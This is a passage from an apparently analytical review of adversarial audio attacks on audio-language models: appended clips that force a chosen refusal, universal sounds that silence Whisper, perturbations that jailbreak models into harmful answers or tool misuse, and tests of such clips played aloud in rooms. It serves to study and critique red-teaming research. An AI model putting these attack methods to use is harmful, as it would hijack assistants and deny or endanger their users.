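At 1,500 milliseconds, the user has already heard half a second of the real answer. If the system adds the clip to the same conversation, the model's input contains part of its own reply between the question and the clip. The optimisation raised the probability

p( yₜ | question, clip )

where yₜ is the attacker's target phrase. The attack now depends on a different probability:

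p( yₜ | question, reply so far, clip )

A high value for one does not guarantee a high value for the other. Qi and colleagues found that the opening words of a text model's reply strongly influence what follows, so a model that has already begun a normal answer might be less likely to suddenly refuse. But a system that treats the clip as an interruption may begin a new reply, which gives the attacker a new set of opening words to control.

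The claim is more convincing for full-duplex models such as GPT-Live, which process sound continuously. Mini-Omni2 might have been suitable for a test. Its developers say it has duplex capabilities, and it was one of the eight models that Chen, Song and colleagues attacked with direct access to the weights.

A test of late clips would need a control, because any noise that an assistant classifies as an interruption, including a cough, can stop its reply. If the attacker only wants to deny the user an answer, a late clip could succeed without the perturbation having any effect. Researchers would have to play the unperturbed carrier at the same moment and count how often the target phrase appeared with each sound.

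### How long the user waits

An appended clip also makes the user wait longer, which could give the attack away. Chen, Song and colleagues estimate the total wait by adding three parts:

| Part | Shortest (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own response time | 400 | 1,500 |
| Gap before the clip | 25 | 25 |
| Length of the clip | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 925 | 2,025 |

They give the range as 925 to 1,925 milliseconds and conclude that the total stays below two seconds, which they treat as the limit of users' patience. The correct upper end is 2,025 milliseconds, 25 milliseconds over that limit. The excess is unlikely to change how a user reacts, but the estimate has no margin at the slow end.

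The assumptions affect the total more. The sum uses the shortest clip tested, but the tests also included five-second clips, which would raise the total to between 5,425 and 6,525 milliseconds. With the short clip, a gap of 300 milliseconds instead of 25 would give a total of 1,200 to 2,300 milliseconds. The model's response time comes from a benchmark of language-model latency. If the benchmark leaves out the silence that a turn detector waits for, a 500-millisecond wait would raise the original total to between 1,425 and 2,525 milliseconds.

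The two-second limit comes from a 1968 paper on conversations between people and computers. People who use a voice assistant every day may instead judge a delay against the assistant's usual speed. The attack more than doubles the wait on the fastest system in the estimate, from 400 to 925 milliseconds, and increases it by 35% on the slowest, from 1,500 to 2,025 milliseconds.

The total wait may also be the wrong measure of suspicion, because the user hears sound for part of it. After a clip of birdsong ends, the remaining silence is about as long as usual, so a person might notice the birdsong but not the delay. Chen, Song and colleagues argue that users will blame longer waits on technical problems, or put up with them in distracting surroundings. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test how people react to a delayed answer. In their listening study, participants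 judged only whether recordings contained instructions and whether those instructions were harmful.

### Clips placed before speech

Researchers had already shown that a short sound can control a speech model when it comes before the speech. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers. Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs a special end token. The researchers optimised a 0.64-second sound to make Whisper output this token first, so that the transcript would be empty. They used one sound per model, and it had to work whatever speech followed.

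The researchers optimised the adversarial sounds on one part of a collection of English audiobook recordings and tested them on another part, which contains 2,939 utterances. Across eight versions of Whisper, the sounds silenced between 97.8% and 99.7% of utterances. Random audio of the same kind had no effect, so simply putting noise before the speech doesn't explain the result. The sounds also silenced at least 92% of utterances in each of three other collections, including television broadcasts and recorded talks.

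The attack failed mostly on longer speech. For the medium-sized multilingual Whisper, utterances that the sound failed to silence averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for those it silenced. Raina and colleagues also measured how strongly small changes in each part of the audio affected the first output token. In successful attacks on this model, the token was about 24 times as sensitive to the adversarial sound as to the speech. In failed attacks, it was about 2.5 times as sensitive to the speech as to the sound. This resembles the competition for attention that Chen, Wang and colleagues observed in audio-language models, although sensitivity and attention are different measurements. These results are a reason to test appended clips after long questions. Chen, Song and colleagues did not break down their success rates by question length.

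Ma and colleagues, from the same Cambridge research group, extended the method to two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and IBM's Granite-Speech. They optimised a fixed sound to make the model return nothing when it received a written instruction to transcribe the speech. The share of utterances that produced an empty reply depended on how long the sound was and on how the model chose its words:

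| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

In greedy search, the model always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several candidate replies (five in this test) and compares them as they grow. Granite-Speech was much harder to silence with beam search, probably because beam search compares an empty reply with longer candidates. The 0.64-second sound did not silence Qwen2-Audio, but it raised the word error rate of the transcripts, from 6.6% to 22.1% with greedy search.

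The half-second appended clips tested by Chen, Song and colleagues nearly always worked, but comparing those results with these figures doesn't show that a clip works better after speech than before it. Their clips were sample-specific, whereas Ma and colleagues needed one sound for all speech. The target replies and some of the models also differed. A fair comparison would put clips of the same length, optimised for the same target, before and after the same recordings.

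Studies of prepended sounds provide little evidence about delay, because a sound at the start of a file always begins at the first audio sample and so has the same position relative to the encoder's steps. An appended clip starts wherever the spoken question ends, so its position can vary. In their main experiments, Raina and colleagues joined the prepended sound to the speech with no gap.

The two positions also suit different attackers. A third-party attacker in a room would have to predict when someone will start speaking to play a sound just before they do, and an assistant might treat that sound as a separate turn. Placing a sound first is much easier for somebody who controls a recording, and Raina and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to hide hate speech from automatic moderation. They also suggest that people could protect private recordings by stopping a recogniser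 from transcribing them.

Encoders such as Whisper's take in at most 30 seconds of audio at a time. If a system cuts off everything beyond that, a clip appended to a 30-second question never reaches the model, although a sound at the start of the recording does. The limit did not matter in the tests by Chen, Song and colleagues because their questions were much shorter. It could protect someone who asks a very long question, but a system that divides long recordings into pieces would still process the clip.

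The evidence for universality does carry over. Both studies show that one fixed sound can control a model's output on speech that was not used to make the sound, and Ma and colleagues show this for an audio-language model with a Whisper encoder. The attacks also had limits that may apply to appended clips. When Raina and colleagues asked Whisper to translate speech into English instead of transcribing it, sounds optimised for transcription became less reliable. The smallest multilingual model still returned nothing for at least 94% of utterances in each of four languages, but the medium-sized model returned nothing for 10.5% of French utterances and 50.7% of German ones. A clip that works reliably after one type of request could similarly fail after another.

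### Time shifts and delays in attacks on speech recognisers

Early universal perturbations for speech recognisers generally had to line up exactly with the speech they covered, according to Ma and colleagues. Later researchers removed this requirement by shifting the perturbation to random starting points during optimisation. Chen, Song and colleagues describe three such attacks, including AdvPulse (2020), which uses perturbations shorter than a second. In those attacks, the perturbation had to finish before the user stopped talking. An appended clip also uses random shifts but plays after the speech ends, which avoids interrupting users, who may stop and start again if they hear another sound while talking.

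Other attackers compute the perturbation while the person is speaking, and delay causes them a different problem. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) built an attack that uses a language model to predict the next words from the first few seconds of speech. A second model then produces a perturbation to play over the following three seconds. The aim is to make a recogniser produce as many errors as possible, rather than a particular sentence. In this study, "delay" means the time between the last speech the attacker hears and the start of the perturbation, during which the person keeps talking.

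They tested the attack on Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser that gets about 2% of words wrong on the same speech without an attack. They varied how long the attacker listened and how long the delay lasted. The table shows the resulting word error rates, with averages calculated from the published figures:

| Delay | 1 s of listening | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 35.6% | 32.7% | 22.7% | 20.6% | 27.9% |
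| 0.5 s | 16.3% | 20.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| 1.0 s | 18.9% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 18.7% | 17.0% |

The average error rate fell by about a third when the delay rose from zero to half a second. Xie and colleagues explain that a longer delay makes the attacker's information less useful, because the perturbation lands on speech further from the words the attacker heard. But the individual figures are irregular. With one second of listening, a one-second delay weakened the attack less than a half-second delay did, so differences of a few points between neighbouring settings may not mean much.

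This drawback doesn't apply to a universal appended clip, which an attacker makes before the user says anything. The researchers found support for this when they tested a single fixed perturbation that did not depend on the speech. Its average error rates were 13.8%, 13.9% and 12.2% at the three delays, so timing made little difference. The perturbation still overlapped speech, though, so this result does not show whether an appended clip would still work after half a second of silence.

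The system as built also cannot achieve the zero-delay results. Xie and colleagues measured its computing time at 564 to 729 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent predicting the next words. Only the one-second setting leaves enough time, and error rates there were 11% to 19%. Reaching the 35.6% that they highlight would require much faster prediction. An attacker with a finished clip only has to play it, so computing time is not an obstacle.

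With no delay, the attack was weaker when the attacker listened for longer. The recogniser's error rate fell from 35.6% after one second of listening to 20.6% after four. An ordinary optimisation attack with access to the complete recording also weakened as the perturbation moved later, with the error rate falling from 17.0% to 12.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that clean speech at the start gives the recogniser context that helps it resist the perturbation. If the same were true of audio-language models, an adversarial clip placed after a whole question would be at a disadvantage.

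Recording length could also explain the decline. Only longer recordings have room for four seconds of listening followed by a three-second perturbation, so the test recordings became longer as the listening time increased. A perturbation of fixed length covers a smaller share of a longer recording and affects fewer of its words. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison combines the effects of listening time and recording length. Appended clips had high success rates in other laboratory tests, which suggests that earlier speech is not a strong protection, at least when the attacker only needs the model to give a fixed refusal.

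The choice of recogniser limits what these results imply for audio-language models. The perturbations still had some effect on HuBERT, which has a similar design to Wav2Vec, but on Whisper-small they left the error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Qwen2-Audio uses a Whisper encoder, so the Wav2Vec figures can't serve as estimates for it. Raina and colleagues showed that adversarial sound can still affect Whisper when it is optimised directly against that model.

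## Laboratory tests of clip length, content and reuse

The ideal clip for a third-party attacker is short, sounds innocent and works after any question. Chen, Song and colleagues tested all three properties, but mostly one at a time. For example, their half-second clips were each made for a single prompt, and they did not report how short a universal clip can be.

### Clip length

The researchers appended clips of 0.5 and 5 seconds to spoken questions that lasted 6.7 seconds on average. They cut carriers of harmless speech, sound effects or music to length, but sped up spoken instructions to refuse until they fitted. At half a second, every kind of clip succeeded 100% of the time except the sped-up instruction, which succeeded more than 80% of the time.

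A half-second clip makes up about 7% of the recording the model receives, and a five-second clip about 43%. An attacker who knows the question therefore needs only a small part of the input to control how the reply begins. Half a second of audio sampled 16,000 times per second contains 8,000 values, and the attacker can change each by as much as the file format allows.

The instruction has more than a dozen words and takes about five seconds to say at a normal pace, so it has to be played roughly ten times faster to fit into half a second. The model probably can't make out words at that speed, so the attack would depend almost entirely on the perturbation, as it does with music. One possible reason for the lower success rate is that the optimisation adjusts the sound before speeding it up, which may restrict the waveforms it can produce. Chen, Song and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

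The experiment tested only two clip lengths, the shorter being half a second. Success was at or near its maximum at both, so the experiment can't show how short a clip could be and still work.

Universal sounds seem to need to be longer than sounds made for one known question. Ma and colleagues' 0.64-second universal sound failed on Qwen2-Audio, although a sound of that length can silence the medium-sized Whisper. They attribute the failure to Qwen2-Audio's size, which is about nine times that of the Whisper model. But Qwen-Audio, which Chen, Song and colleagues used for most of their detailed tests, is about as large as Qwen2-Audio. Their half-second clips more likely succeeded because they had to work after only one known question.

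### Speech, sound effects and music

In the sample-specific third-party tests, success was close to 100% on all eight models with every kind of carrier, so these results can't show which carrier is best. The user-attacker tests are more informative because their success rates are lower. Their carriers were either spoken harmful requests, at normal or increased speed, or audio with no request in it (harmless speech, sound effects or music), where the perturbation alone had to bring out the prohibited answer.

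Chen, Song and colleagues ran these tests on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and then on all 520. The table shows per-trial success rates. The last column is the average of the published figures for the eight models.

| Carrier | Qwen2-Audio, 50 requests | Qwen2-Audio, 520 requests | Eight models, 520 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | 83.6% | 86.7% | 71.0% |
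| Speeded-up request | 79.8% | 78.6% | 70.3% |
| Harmless speech | 67.5% | 80.7% | 65.2% |
| Sound effect | 94.4% | 86.8% | 68.6% |
| Music | 88.2% | 86.9% | 68.7% |

On Qwen2-Audio, sound effects beat harmless speech by 27 percentage points with 50 requests, but the difference was 6 points with 520, so most of the original gap probably came from the small sample. Averaged over the eight models, the best and worst carriers are less than 6 points apart, while the models range from about 44% for Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2 to 86% for LLaSM.

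The carrier probably matters so little because the perturbation could be as large as the file format allowed. The carrier is then little more than a starting point for the optimisation, and the finished clip may not sound much like the original birdsong or music.

The choice of carrier could matter more when the perturbation has to be quiet. Chen, Wang and colleagues designed AudioHijack to make the altered recording sound as if it were made in a slightly echoing room. The remaining difference accounted for about one part in 700 of the finished sound's energy for sound effects, 850 for speech and 1,000 for music. They recommend music because its natural reverberation conceals the changes. On a second measure, which compares the shape of the sound's spectrum, sound effects changed least, probably because they contain many silences. They compared carriers only on distortion, so it is unclear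 whether the carrier that hides a perturbation best also makes the attack most effective.

### Whether the spoken instruction works alone

Chen, Song and colleagues don't report how often their unperturbed carriers steered the model, although they use such cases to explain why appended clips kept working after audio compression. The rate matters because an attacker who could succeed by saying the carrier's words would not need the model's weights or any optimisation.

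Their other experiments suggest that the words alone seldom produced the target phrase on Qwen-Audio. When clips optimised on a single question were played after other questions, success fell to nearly 0% with every carrier, including the one that openly speaks the instruction. If the words had been enough, those clips would have kept working. Clips optimised without room echoes also failed completely in a real room, where ordinary speech usually remains intelligible. These results make it less likely that the words explain why the clips tolerated delay, but the evidence is indirect because an unlimited perturbation may have made the words hard to recognise.

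The researchers also give an example from GPT-4o-Audio, a commercial OpenAI model, in which a user asks how many stars there are in the solar system and the attacker's instruction follows. When the instruction was unaltered, the model ignored it and correctly answered that there is one. After the researchers added the perturbation, the model gave the attacker's phrase instead. This is a single case chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often the unaltered instruction fails.

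On Qwen2-Audio, the spoken words in a clip seem to contribute to its effect. Adding a defensive reminder to the system's instructions made the clips without a spoken instruction much less effective, while those with one kept working.

With little extra work, the researchers could have tested whether the instruction's words were enough on their own. They could have played the unaltered instruction after each of the 50 questions, ten times on each model, and reported the success rate next to the rate for the optimised clip. They exclude prompts that "succeed without attacks" from their rates, but don't make clear whether this means the question alone or the question followed by the unaltered instruction. If it means the second, the exclusions would remove the cases in which the words were enough.

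Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested attacks that use ordinary speech. They paired a typed question about a research abstract with audio into which they had inserted a second, spoken question. An attack succeeded if the model followed the spoken question instead of the user's. The share of attacks that failed differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least robust of the five models. GPT-4o-Audio was among the least robust and Phi-4-Multimodal among the most.

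The GPT-4o-Audio result and the stars example seem to conflict because the tasks are very different. Answering a second sensible question is normal for an assistant, whereas the attacker in the other study wanted an exact, rude refusal. The plain-speech baseline therefore depends heavily on what the speech asks for, and a high rate for one request doesn't imply a high rate for another.

Hou and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions well were generally easier to mislead with injected speech, though this is only suggestive because it rests on a trend line through five models. Everyday noises such as running water, which contain no instruction, gave a slight trend in the opposite direction. The researchers describe the beginning of the audio as an especially influential position, although the best position was consistent across models in only some of their scenarios. If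 plain speech generally works better at the beginning, an attacker who can only add sound at the end must use optimisation to overcome that disadvantage.

### Easy and difficult targets

In the study by Chen, Song and colleagues, the third-party attacker had less control than the user attacker, but its clips almost always worked. The user attacker's clips succeeded on at most 64% of prompts on LLaMA-Omni. This is largely because the two attackers had different goals.

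The third-party attacker wanted the assistant to answer every question with the same short refusal, so the researchers optimised the clip to produce that exact phrase and tested for the same phrase. It contains a swear word that an assistant is unlikely to use by chance, so a match is good evidence that the clip caused it.

When the attacker was the user, the optimisation targeted only the opening of the model's reply. To succeed, however, an attack had to make the model give a harmful answer to the specific request, despite safety training against such requests. The classifier that judged the replies had instructions not to count vague or very short answers, so a clip could produce the target opening and still fail.

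The near-100% figure therefore doesn't show that an attacker who can only add sound after the spoken prompt is more likely to obtain dangerous information. To compare the two attackers fairly, both would need the same target.

One experiment on Qwen-Audio tested attacks by users seeking prohibited content. Appending the adversarial sound to the spoken request generally worked less well than laying it over the request. The researchers suggest that safety filters detect a separate suffix more easily, but they did not test this explanation, which fits a commercial service better than an open model that researchers run themselves.

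They also tried eight other target sentences for the third-party attacker, again on Qwen-Audio. Each carrier was an instruction to say the target sentence, spoken at three times normal speed. The targets included insults, false medical claims and encouragement of violence. Per-trial success ranged from 88.6% for encouragement of self-harm to 100% for the phone-number sentence described earlier. These results are better evidence than the refusal test that an appended clip can make a model say something its developer prohibits. But the attacker wrote the sentences, and making a model repeat a hateful remark is easier than making it work out and explain a dangerous procedure.

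Length alone doesn't determine how difficult a target is. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of making a model misuse a tool, such as a web search or a file download. One target was a complete command in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, and the other was a short English sentence announcing the action. The JSON target triggered the intended action more often in five of the six comparisons. The largest gap was on Ultravox-v5, where a file download succeeded in 100% of trials with JSON and 86% with the English sentence, even though the model produced that sentence in 98% of trials. The researchers suspect that these models carry out JSON commands more reliably than stated intentions because developers have trained them heavily on structured output.

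Attack success also drops more under worse conditions when the target is an exact string. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced success fastest for tool misuse, because one wrong character can break a command. A refusal can still deny the user an answer if its wording changes slightly. The same study found that tool misuse and phishing links were more sensitive than other targets to short carriers.

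### Reuse across prompts

Chen, Song and colleagues tested whether third-party attackers could reuse a clip across questions on Qwen-Audio. Clips optimised on a single question almost never worked after others, but clips optimised on five questions at a time had a success rate of at least 73% on unseen questions with every kind of carrier. That minimum comes from the paper's results section, while its introduction gives 76%. The researchers don't explain the difference, which amounts to one or two questions in a set of 50 and doesn't affect the conclusion.

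The optimisation draws a fresh set of five questions at each step, so it uses far more than five in all. The experiment shows that a clip made with varied questions can work when appended to new ones, but it does not show how many different questions an attacker needs. It compares one question with a whole collection and tests no numbers in between.

For a wider range of models, the researchers published only user-attacker results. These per-trial rates compare one perturbation for many spoken requests with a separate perturbation for each:

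| Model | Separate perturbations | One universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| SALMONN | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| Mini-Omni | 40.3% | 35.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 53.6% | 37.1% |
| LLaSM | 85.8% | 44.0% |
| BLSP | 69.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 83.6% | 32.0% |

Qwen-Audio had the largest gain from a universal perturbation, while Qwen2-Audio lost more than 50 points. Qwen-Audio is also the only model with published third-party results on reuse, so the 73% may be too optimistic for other models. But the drop in the table may not fully carry over to appended clips, because the universal user-attacker perturbation had a size limit that they don't have.

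The researchers suggest that the universal perturbation worked better on Qwen-Audio because training on many requests makes a perturbation less dependent on one random sequence of words. The sample is probably too small to support an explanation. The Qwen-Audio percentages, here and in the transfer tests, all fit a set of only eight requests with ten attempts each. These would be the requests left after the researchers excluded those the model answered without an attack. If so, the rise in the per-prompt rate from 87.5% to 100% comes from a single request, and Qwen-Audio answered 42 of the 50 harmful requests when someone simply spoke them.

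Chen, Wang and colleagues' AudioHijack recordings optimised on a single context worked with unseen instructions in at least 18% of trials, more often than the single-question appended clips. Their recordings were 15 seconds long, and a judge model counted any reply that showed the intended behaviour as a success, even if the wording differed. Either difference could have raised the rate. For recordings optimised over many instructions, success barely changed as the user's instruction got longer. Results varied more with spoken instructions than with typed ones, and success fell slightly beyond 100 tokens, which the researchers attribute to differences between speakers and recording conditions.

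A clip that works across many prompts may not work for every speaker. Ma and colleagues optimised "selective" sounds that silence a model only if the speech has a chosen attribute, such as the speaker's gender or language. They trained each sound to produce an empty reply to speech with the attribute and the model's normal reply to all other speech. They report that these attacks can be highly effective, though they tested sounds placed before speech. An appended clip could be selective unintentionally, for example by working after most English questions but rarely after French ones, and an average success rate might not reveal this.

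### Ten-second carriers and long recordings

Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how much audio and how many example instructions AudioHijack needs. They used Voxtral-Mini, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, and tested each altered recording with instructions that were not used to optimise it. The table gives the lowest rates across types of misbehaviour, with separate figures for how often the target phrase appeared and how often the model showed the intended misbehaviour.

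| Setting | Target phrase appeared | Intended behaviour occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5-second carrier | at least 71% | at least 63% |
| 10-second carrier | at least 87% | at least 75% |
| 20 example instructions | at least 81% | at least 64% |
| 50 example instructions | at least 85% | at least 85% |

They conclude that an effective attack needs a carrier of about 10 seconds and that 10 to 20 example instructions are enough. The results they describe in detail begin at 20 instructions, so the claim that 10 are enough has less support. The 10-second figure depends on what counts as effective, because with a 7.5-second carrier the target phrase still appeared in at least 71% of trials, close to the 73% that Chen, Song and colleagues regard as evidence of universality.

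The long-recording test on Gemma-3n used company earnings calls, and the aim was to make the model claim that it could not hear the audio. With a 15-second altered segment, the full results were:

| Recording length | Share altered | Target phrase appeared | Intended behaviour occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25.0% | 100% | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 8.3% | 100% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 5.0% | 95% | 76% |
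| 7 minutes | 3.6% | 82% | 73% |
| 9 minutes | 2.8% | 78% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5% | 66% | 58% |

In the three-minute recordings, the phrase appeared every time, but the intended behaviour occurred in only 85% of trials. In the rest, the model presumably went on to deal with the recording after producing the phrase. Counting only the opening words, as the third-party tests of appended clips did, would have missed this weakening.

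Longer altered segments seem to succeed more often even when they make up the same share of the recording. A 15-second segment in a five-minute recording succeeded in 76% of trials, while a 30-second segment in a ten-minute recording succeeded in 89%, though each made up 5% of the audio. The test used the smallest model in the study and a target that resembles a simple refusal, so the results may differ for larger models or harder targets.

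Several differences could explain why AudioHijack needed about 10 seconds of audio when some appended clips needed only half a second. One is that the AudioHijack recordings had to work with instructions the attacker had never seen, while the half-second clips only had to work after one known question. Ma and colleagues also needed longer universal sounds for Qwen2-Audio, even though their target, an empty reply, was at least as simple as a refusal. This suggests that having to work with unseen instructions accounts for part of the gap.

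AudioHijack's limit on audible changes, which appended clips don't have, probably explains much of the rest. If each moment of sound can change only slightly, a longer carrier gives the attacker more places to make changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues also explain the better results with longer carriers this way.

The targets also differed. AudioHijack's minimum rates cover phishing links and tool commands, which are harder to induce than a fixed refusal, so a 7.5-second carrier may be longer than necessary for the easiest targets. Position may also matter, because an appended clip is the last sound before the reply, while an attacker using AudioHijack can't control where the user's instruction falls.

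Neither study varied these conditions separately. An experiment could start with a half-second clip that works after one question, then require it to work after unseen questions, and then limit how audible the perturbation may be, recording the shortest successful clip at each stage. The second stage applies to an attacker at a kiosk who doesn't mind an odd noise, and the results of Ma and colleagues suggest that this attacker would need a clip of a few seconds.

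## Tests in real rooms and with human listeners

When an attacker plays a clip aloud, the model receives a recording that differs from the file the attacker optimised. In the notation used earlier, with ⊗ for convolution, the recording of an appended clip is roughly

m ⊗ r ⊗ ℓ ⊗ (x⁰ + δ) + n

where ℓ describes how the loudspeaker changes the sound, r is the room impulse response, m describes the microphone and n is background noise. Chen, Song and colleagues allowed only for r when they optimised their clips, but in their room tests the clips had to survive all four.

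### How playback changes a clip

Small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies weakly, and many distort when they play loudly. The formula leaves out distortion because convolution describes only effects that scale in proportion to the input sound. Distortion may be a particular problem for appended clips, since their perturbations can be as loud as the file format allows.

Echoes spread each moment of the clip over the moments that follow. If a room's echoes take half a second to fade, a half-second clip reaches the microphone as about a second of overlapping sound. Speech usually stays intelligible, but a perturbation depends on finer detail. Chen, Song and colleagues found evidence of this when they played earlier user-attacker methods in a room. VoiceJailbreak, which uses hand-written fictional stories read aloud with no perturbation, succeeded about as often in the room as from a file.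 An attack that computes a perturbation without allowing for echoes did well from a file but never worked in the room.

Direct sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance from the loudspeaker doubles, while echoes stay at a similar level throughout the room, so a microphone farther away picks up a larger share of echo. Chen, Song and colleagues used a room of 140 cubic metres. If its echoes took 0.6 seconds to fade by 60 decibels, which would be ordinary for a furnished room, they would be as loud as the direct sound at about 0.9 metres from a loudspeaker that radiates equally in all directions. Real loudspeakers send more sound forwards, so the distance would be somewhat greater. At 3 metres, the microphone would probably pick up mostly echo.

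Microphones also differ, even in good conditions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes playback attacks on systems that verify a speaker's identity. The researchers had many combinations of attack, loudspeaker and microphone to record, so they worked in a soundproof studio and fixed the distance at 0.3 metres. They still had to discard the recordings from one microphone because of low-frequency noise. Phones and smart speakers often add processing, such as noise suppression, which can change a clip further.

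Researchers who attacked speech recognisers met these problems first. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a recogniser transcribe sentences they chose, but their examples stopped working when played through the air. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs and got them to survive playback by adding noise during optimisation to imitate real devices. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) optimised over many simulated rooms, though they also tested the results in simulation. Chen, Song and colleagues' room-echo term follows the same approach.

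### One room and two loudspeaker layouts

Chen, Song and colleagues tested their attack on Qwen-Audio in a single indoor room with noise from an air conditioner, a ticking clock, conversation outside and traffic. One loudspeaker played the user's question, a second played the appended clip, and a phone recorded both. The loudspeakers stood 1 metre from the phone, either on opposite sides of it or on the same side, 60 degrees apart.

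The per-prompt success rate was 100% with the loudspeakers on opposite sides and 70% with both on the same side. When the researchers left room echoes out of the optimisation, no clip succeeded. In a separate test where the user was the attacker and the loudspeaker was 2 metres from the phone, the per-prompt rate was 88%. The other Qwen-Audio results suggest that this test used eight requests. If so, seven succeeded, and one more failure would have lowered the rate by about 12 points.

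The researchers do not explain the difference between the layouts. The angle between the sources of the question and the clip should not matter much in itself, because the two play one after the other and hardly interfere with each other. The position of the clip's loudspeaker relative to the walls or the phone's microphone could have mattered more. Two layouts are too few to separate these causes, but the experiment does show that moving a loudspeaker can make the attack much less effective even when the distance stays the same.

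The room tests used only "Base" clips, which contain an audible spoken instruction. Chen, Song and colleagues report no room results for clips made from harmless speech, birdsong or music, which a third-party attacker would need to hide the attack. "Base" clips may work better in a room than these would, because some of their words could survive the echoes along with the perturbation. The researchers do not say whether the clips were universal or made separately for each question.

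A loudspeaker played the question in the same room, so the recordings contained the question's echoes and the background noise that the optimisation left out. However, no person spoke the question in the room, and the experiment fed recordings to models instead of attacking a voice assistant in use. It did not test an assistant's turn detector or any filtering that its microphones apply.

### Distance

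Chen, Song and colleagues repeated the test on eight models at 1, 2 and 3 metres, with the loudspeakers on opposite sides of the phone. Each cell gives the per-trial rate followed by the per-prompt rate.

| Model | 1 metre | 2 metres | 3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 70% / 100% | 40% / 40% | 22% / 30% |
| Mini-Omni | 80% / 100% | 64% / 88% | 40% / 66% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 82% / 100% | 66% / 90% | 42% / 68% |
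| SALMONN | 84% / 100% | 68% / 92% | 44% / 70% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% / 100% | 66% / 90% | 42% / 68% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 78% / 98% | 62% / 86% | 38% / 62% |
| BLSP | 80% / 100% | 64% / 88% | 40% / 66% |
| LLaSM | 66% / 94% | 48% / 72% | 28% / 46% |

Per-trial success was between 66% and 84% at 1 metre and between 22% and 44% at 3 metres. The average across the eight models fell from 78% to 60% and then to 37%. These averages estimate the threat from a third-party attacker better than the per-prompt rates that the researchers emphasise. At 3 metres, a victim would get the reply the attacker wanted just over a third of the time, if the clip started at the right moment.

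Some of the variation between attempts must come from the room. For both LLaMA-Omni and BLSP, each model's per-trial and per-prompt rates were identical in the digital tests but differed by 20 points or more at every distance in the room. This is probably because each playback produced a slightly different recording, and small differences decided whether the clip worked.

Some clips also failed consistently. If every attempt at 3 metres had an independent 37% chance of success, 99% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in ten attempts, but on average only about 60% did. Repeating the same clip would not have helped the attacker much with the remaining prompts.

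The exact figures call for caution because they fall so regularly. Six of the eight models lost exactly 16 points of per-trial success between 1 and 2 metres, and exactly 24 more between 2 and 3 metres. Chance would normally make separate measurements on 50 questions differ by a few points. Qwen-Audio's two rates differ at 1 and 3 metres but are equal at 2 metres, which would mean that each clip worked on all ten attempts or on none at that distance. The researchers comment on neither pattern. The table is good evidence that success falls with distance, but weaker evidence about how the models compare.

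It is also unclear whether the loudspeaker playing the question moved along with the one playing the clip. If only the clip's loudspeaker moved, from 1 to 3 metres away, the clip's direct sound would have become about 9.5 decibels weaker relative to the question. An attacker could offset part of that by playing the clip louder, but this could draw attention and would make the echoes louder by the same amount.

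### Other playback studies

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) studied two attacks on Qwen2-Audio, using access to its weights. One uses two or four seconds of noise to make the model produce a chosen phrase, such as a wake phrase or a request to delete calendar events. The other plays noise over the user's speech so that the model misunderstands it. The researchers report that both attacks can work when the noise is played through the air.

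Neither attack uses an appended clip. In the digital version of the chosen-phrase attack, which succeeded in every trial, the model received only the noise and an empty text prompt. This is easier than overriding a user who has just spoken, because the input contained no question. The target was also text that the model itself outputs. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the test is basic and leaves out real wake-word detection and checks on payments.

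They also prepared their sounds for playback by applying three random changes during optimisation instead of using room impulse responses. They added noise, used SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of the spectrogram, and rotated the sound in time, as if it were playing in a loop and the recording had started at a random point. This preparation suits an attacker who plays background noise continuously and doesn't know when the device will start listening, whereas Chen, Song and colleagues modelled echoes and a short gap after a question.

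As a control for the attack that disrupts speech, Sadasivan and colleagues also tested random noise of similar strength. They counted how often the model's uncertainty about its transcript exceeded a level that it exceeds only 1% of the time on clean speech. In digital tests at the quieter of two settings, this happened for 15.5% of recordings with adversarial noise and 5.7% with random noise, so roughly a third of the apparent effect came from adding any noise at all.

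In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that play while the user is talking. Their attacker has no access to the model's weights. The instructions are ordinary speech that the researchers altered to make it inaudible, noise-like or hard for a person to follow, for example by changing its speed or translating it. They varied the distance, angle and overlap with the user's speech, and also tried some of the attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with human volunteers.

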